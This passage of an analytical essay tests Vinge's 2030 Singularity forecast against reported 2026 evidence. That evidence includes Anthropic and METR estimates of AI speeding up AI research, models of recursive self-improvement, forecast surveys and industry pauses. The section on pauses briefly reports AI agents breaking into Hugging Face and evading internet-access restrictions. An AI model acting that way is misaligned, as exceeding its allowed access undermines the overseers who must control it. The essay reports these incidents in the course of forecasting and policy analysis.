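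Brain interfaces are much further behind. Marcus expects them to improve greatly, but nobody has used one to become more intelligent than other people. So far this counts against Vinge's expectation that connecting people to computers would be easier than building a separate mind, at least for direct links to the brain.

### Whether machines are taking higher-level jobs

Vinge also expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs before the event. The clearest sign of this in 2026 is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, the August update to their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

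As their title indicates, they did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy. The 19 per cent gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated that share of those jobs. Employers may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as an uncertain economy.

Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had held back from hiring partly because they thought AI could do more of the work. Executives were now planning to add people, and some wanted to rehire after layoffs, because of AI's costs and limitations. Marcus calls this the "Klarna Effect", after the payments company. It is evidence that AI had not already taken over the work, but companies could still automate the same jobs later with better or cheaper systems.

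Vinge's claim is therefore at most partly right. AI systems now do some very high-level work, but they do only part of the job and have not replaced the people who hold it. Mathematicians still have to choose problems, check what a Lean file actually proves and explain the result. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, leading mathematicians were excited by AI's progress, but many criticised the laboratories for publishing papers that were almost impossible to follow.

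AI has also advanced in a different order from the one Vinge pictured, in which automation climbs from lower-level to higher-level jobs. It reached research mathematics before it could do many jobs that require less education, especially physical ones. Moravec's image of computers flooding a landscape of human skills fits this better, because he put theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks.

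## AI speeding its own development, and the odds for the years to 2030

AI systems now do some of the skilled work of AI research. This matters for Vinge's forecast because only about four years remain, and how much progress fits into them depends on how fast developers can work. At the earlier pace, 2027 through 2030 would bring four years' worth of progress. At a steady twice that pace, they would bring eight. If the pace is twice the earlier one in 2027 and then doubles every year, they would bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 30 years' worth.

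### Anthropic's figures about its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI works without any human. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, but did none of it fully autonomously.

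The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore reporting on itself, with its own models as judges. Because most of the work was rated "collaborates" or "leads", a small shift in the line between them could change the 26 per cent figure a lot.

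The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with the other tasks too, but people have to check what it produces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

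Anthropic also wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two. The research organisation METR read the private version and calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is too close to 2 to distinguish given this much uncertainty.

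In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### METR's outside estimate

METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic kept up a rate in that range through 2030, it would make as much progress as would have taken five to twelve years at the old pace.

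The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

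METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

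METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's own claims, because METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions. But it worked from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important steps. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing that evidence would have given other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

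The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. In May, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

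Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because the acceleration had lasted only about a year and people still directed the research. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and twelve months is only a quarter of the time left in Vinge's forecast.

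### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing runaway acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their model represents Hanson's 1998 objection, that improvements get harder to find, as a number that can in principle be measured from data.

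Their calculation follows one extra point on Epoch AI's index around a loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage. Nobody has measured this percentage well.
2. More research produces more efficient training methods. Both research effort and training efficiency had been roughly tripling every year, so the calculation assumes that 15 per cent more research effort eventually brings 15 per cent more efficiency.
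3. More efficient training raises the next model's score. On past data, 15 per cent more efficiency adds about one point, the same as the original gain.

The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Below that, each gain leads to a smaller one, and the extra progress fades unless companies add more people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9 per cent. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive, which over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. This self-reported gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent.

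The conclusion that the loop is too weak is uncertain because one of its inputs is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

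Later staff polls at Anthropic would, if accurate, suggest a stronger loop. Self-reported productivity rose from about six times to twelve times within a few months. At the threshold rate of 15 per cent per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the loop would have passed the threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher. That possibility doesn't make the polls more credible, but it is a reason to measure productivity properly.

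Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as writing code or proving theorems, from broad ones that matter in messier work. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because software can check the results. METR's twofold estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Faster progress in narrow abilities could produce much better theorem provers by 2030 without a system that learns a new job as a person does. But a strong enough narrow system might discover how to make models that learn from much less data and keep learning as they work, two of the abilities current systems lack.

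In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, a stricter standard than the economists' self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic wrote in June that such self-improvement had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Jack Clark, another of its co-founders, said in May that there was a 60 per cent chance that a system able to do this would exist by the end of 2028.

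In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. An AI system that did this would not necessarily be more intelligent than a human in Vinge's sense, but it would have more than two years to help build one that is before his range ends in 2030.

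### How other forecasts have moved

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2061, 31 years after the end of Vinge's range. The even-chance date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

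These answers depend heavily on wording. Researchers AI Impacts asked about full automation of every occupation, instead of every task, gave it an even chance only by 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at about 80 per cent and, assuming it does arrive by then, gave 2050 as the date. Together, these figures imply a chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

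| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
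| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests including a Turing test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a long Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

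In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said later that year that he expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Mowshowitz puts METR's twofold estimate several months ahead of the scenario.

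None of the forecasts in the table is for exactly the event Vinge predicted. The tests behind the 2028 date are easier than matching a human mind, and a system could pass all of them without being able to learn a job. The standard of doing every task more cheaply than people includes physical work, which Vinge didn't require. The institute's definition is closer to his 1993 standard but stricter, because an ordinary human mind does not outperform leading professionals in every field. Someone who accepts the experts' 2050 date could therefore still think Vinge's event likely somewhat earlier, though probably not twenty years earlier.

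### The case for a much longer wait

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists ten conditions that would all have to be met. They estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones and multiplied them to reach 0.4 per cent. They gave a 60 per cent chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms and a 40 per cent chance that AI systems would learn faster than humans. Other conditions were that the systems cost less than $25 an hour to run, that manufacturers produce cheap robots, and that no war, pandemic or regulation derails the work.

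Vinge's event doesn't require all ten conditions, because a superhuman mind could be expensive, rare and without a body. Without the conditions on running costs, robots and the mass production of chips, the paper's estimates give a probability of about 9 per cent. That is still very low, even though it is for 2043, thirteen years after Vinge's limit.

Multiplying ten estimates also magnifies any bias they share. If each is 10% too low, the product is only about a third of what it should be. The estimates date from 2023, before there was much evidence of AI speeding up AI research, so a reader could reasonably raise the ones for algorithms and learning now.

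Cunningham and colleagues give more specific reasons why progress might slow. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so if AI generates many more ideas, they could be left waiting to run experiments. AI systems may find the easy improvements quickly and then run out. Some past gains came from cleaning up training data, which developers can do only once. Investment may also reach the limit of what the economy can afford. Any of these could postpone Vinge's event beyond 2030, but none is a reason to think it impossible.

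### Competition and the pauses of 2026

In 1993, Vinge argued that "we cannot prevent the Singularity", because people compete and the technology makes it possible. He thought people could only influence the conditions under which it begins. The events of 2026 are the first serious test of his claim.

AI companies paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal safety tests.

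On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely by themselves, and President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In a statement described by Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

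Anthropic's position supports part of Vinge's argument. It said in June that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads, so it proposed a pause that several companies in several countries could verify. METR's assessment, which overlapped with Amodei's appeal, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. This speedup doesn't prove that Anthropic's call for a joint pause is insincere.

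By December, the companies were discussing how a shared limit might work. Pachocki had proposed that each company commit to "common limits" and cross one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss figures. He wanted to collaborate but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.

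The pauses so far fit Vinge's view of competition fairly well, since they lasted only weeks and individual companies imposed them after accidents. But a few months is too short a time to show that a lasting agreement is impossible, and Vinge did not consider every obstacle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition can slow progress towards superhuman intelligence even if the opponents don't agree about it.

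Vinge claimed both that superhuman intelligence would arrive by 2030 and that nobody could prevent it. If a pause delayed it from 2030 to 2032, only the second claim would be right.

### What the forecast implies for 2027 to 2030

Vinge never turned "surprised" into a probability, so this calculation is only illustrative. Suppose he meant a 5 per cent chance that the event would come before 2005 and a 5 per cent chance that it would come after 2030 or never. That leaves 90 per cent for the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, or about 3.5 percentage points per year if he spread it evenly. Suppose also that the event doesn't happen in the last weeks of 2026.

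Removing the years up to the end of 2026 then leaves 13.8 points for 2027 to 2030 and 5 points for later or never. The chance that the event comes by the end of 2030 is therefore 13.8 out of 18.8, or about 73 per cent.

Other readings give lower numbers. One takes "surprised" to mean a 10 per cent chance on each side. Another keeps 5 per cent on each side but uses a bell curve, which makes the middle of the range more likely than its ends. The table shows the chance left under each reading as the years pass without the event.

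| No event by the end of | 5% on each side, spread evenly | 10% on each side, spread evenly | 5% on each side, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73% | 55% | 61% |
| 2027 | 68% | 48% | 51% |
| 2028 | 58% | 38% | 39% |
| 2029 | 41% | 24% | 22% |

These figures describe what someone who kept Vinge's assumptions should believe now. They aren't evidence that the assumptions are right, and the only information about AI since 1993 that they include is that the event hasn't happened.

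The results stay high mainly because so little probability lies after 2030. Vinge's 1998 ranking of outcomes suggests he may have given "no Singularity" more than 5 per cent. If he had put 40 per cent on after 2030 or never, 5 per cent on before 2005, and spread the other 55 evenly over the years between, the chance of arrival by 2030 would be about 17 per cent if it had not happened by the end of 2026.

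The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of a pause. If every developer in the world stopped for a year, and this delayed the event by a year regardless of when it was due, the 73 per cent in the first reading would fall to 55 per cent.

### What would settle the forecast by 31 December 2030

To clearly fulfill Vinge's forecast, a system would have to both learn new work and do it. Independent testers could give it a wide range of unfamiliar desk jobs, with the training a new employee gets. If it learned nearly all of them as well as a competent person, remembered what it had learned and worked much faster, it would meet Vinge's 1993 standard. To meet his 2010 definition, it would also have to surpass the best people in every intellectual and creative field. Passing Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029 would not by itself settle whether the forecast had come true.

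The forecast would clearly fail if every AI system at the end of 2030 still lacked some mental ability that nearly all adults have, and no network or person joined to a computer had become superhuman either. Judges might have to wait before declaring failure, because a superhuman system that existed in a laboratory by the deadline would count even if it became public only in 2031. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, relied partly on models the company had not released.

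Some disagreements would survive even if everyone knew exactly what the systems could do:

- A machine might surpass every scientist but fail at something an office trainee finds easy.
- His first route required computers that are "awake". Anyone who takes this to mean conscious could reject a machine that passed every test of ability.
- A person working with an AI system might achieve superhuman results, and people could dispute whether the person had become more intelligent or had only used a very good tool.
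- If systems improve gradually, people could still choose different years for the event.

An international agreement to stop AI development would make Vinge's forecast easier to judge. He allowed for a delay only in case of a major catastrophe, and a successful agreement is not one. If the agreement held past the end of 2030 and no superhuman intelligence had appeared, his date would be wrong. His claim that nobody could prevent the event would also be wrong for as long as the agreement held.
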